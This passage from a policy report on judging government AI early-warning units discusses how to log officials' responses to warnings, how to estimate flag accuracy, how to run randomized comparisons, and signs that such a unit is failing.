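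The unit should also log what people did with each warning. The official's written answer to a scanner's note can serve as the log if it adds a line on what the official would have done without the note. If the official writes "We had already planned this," the unit can't take credit for the decision. If an official dropped the matter and nothing happened, the warning was probably wrong. If a company found and repaired the exact fault the note described, the unit deserves some credit, and more if attackers later tried to use that fault elsewhere.

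Some cases will stay unresolved. For example, no public evidence shows whether the US restrictions on Anthropic's models in June 2026 prevented any attacks. The unit should therefore report its flag accuracy as a range, which would be 20–35% for the illustrative unit with six unresolved cases. Outside reviewers should decide which cases count as unresolved, perhaps every two years. To guard against bias in the reviewers' own judgments, the unit can mix its flagged and rejected signals in one unlabelled list and ask the reviewers which ones became real.

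The most convincing test is to compare places that acted on a warning with places that didn't, but it is easy to get wrong. If some power companies repair a flaw within a week of a warning and others take two months, the quick ones will probably suffer fewer break-ins. They are also likely to be better run, so the warning may not be the reason.

Britain's new vulnerability centre could make a fairer comparison, because it can't check every network at once. It should start with the most dangerous ones. It could then check the rest in random order and compare those already checked with those still waiting. This wouldn't lengthen the average wait, since some networks have to wait anyway. But serious break-ins are rare, so the centre might need to compare hundreds of networks or measure something more common, such as the number of known flaws left open.

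### Signs that a unit is failing

Accuracy figures take years to build up. A funder can spot several kinds of failure in an afternoon.

| Sign | How to check |
|---|---|
| Reports repeat the news | Take the last 20 items and find the first national press story about each. If most of the stories came first, the unit is writing press summaries. |
| No named reader | Ask who has to answer each report. Then phone three of those people and ask what the last one said. |
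| No item ever dropped | Count what the unit removed from its watch list in the past year. |
| Nothing that could turn out wrong | Count the predictions that have both a date and a probability. |
| Nearly every flag comes true | Compare the flags with an outsider's list of the year's new harms. The unit may be flagging only safe bets. |
| Every item concerns the latest crisis | Count the items about risks on which nobody had an open case. |

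Even researchers can easily make the mistake of repeating the news. *Trouble on the horizon* criticizes many studies of invasive species for using the term "horizon scanning" to mean gathering near-term information, and says that a survey of hot topics is not a scan. An AI early warning unit needs some near-term information, but if its staff gather nothing else, the government is paying for monitoring that it calls early warning and has nobody looking for new risks.

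The lack of a reader can be harder to notice, because a unit may publish a lot and look busy. *Anticipatory governance for newcomers* describes British horizon scanning as good on paper but fragmented in practice, with departments working separately and an administration that undervalues preparing for the future. One scanning project lasted only about two years. A scanning team can't make up for the lack of a reader by writing better reports, so the funder should first find out whether anyone in government has the job of using them.

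A single sign may have an innocent explanation. A unit in its first year won't have dropped much, and any unit will write many notes about a real crisis that dominates the year. If several signs persist after two years, the funder should change the unit's leadership or its reporting line before giving it more money.
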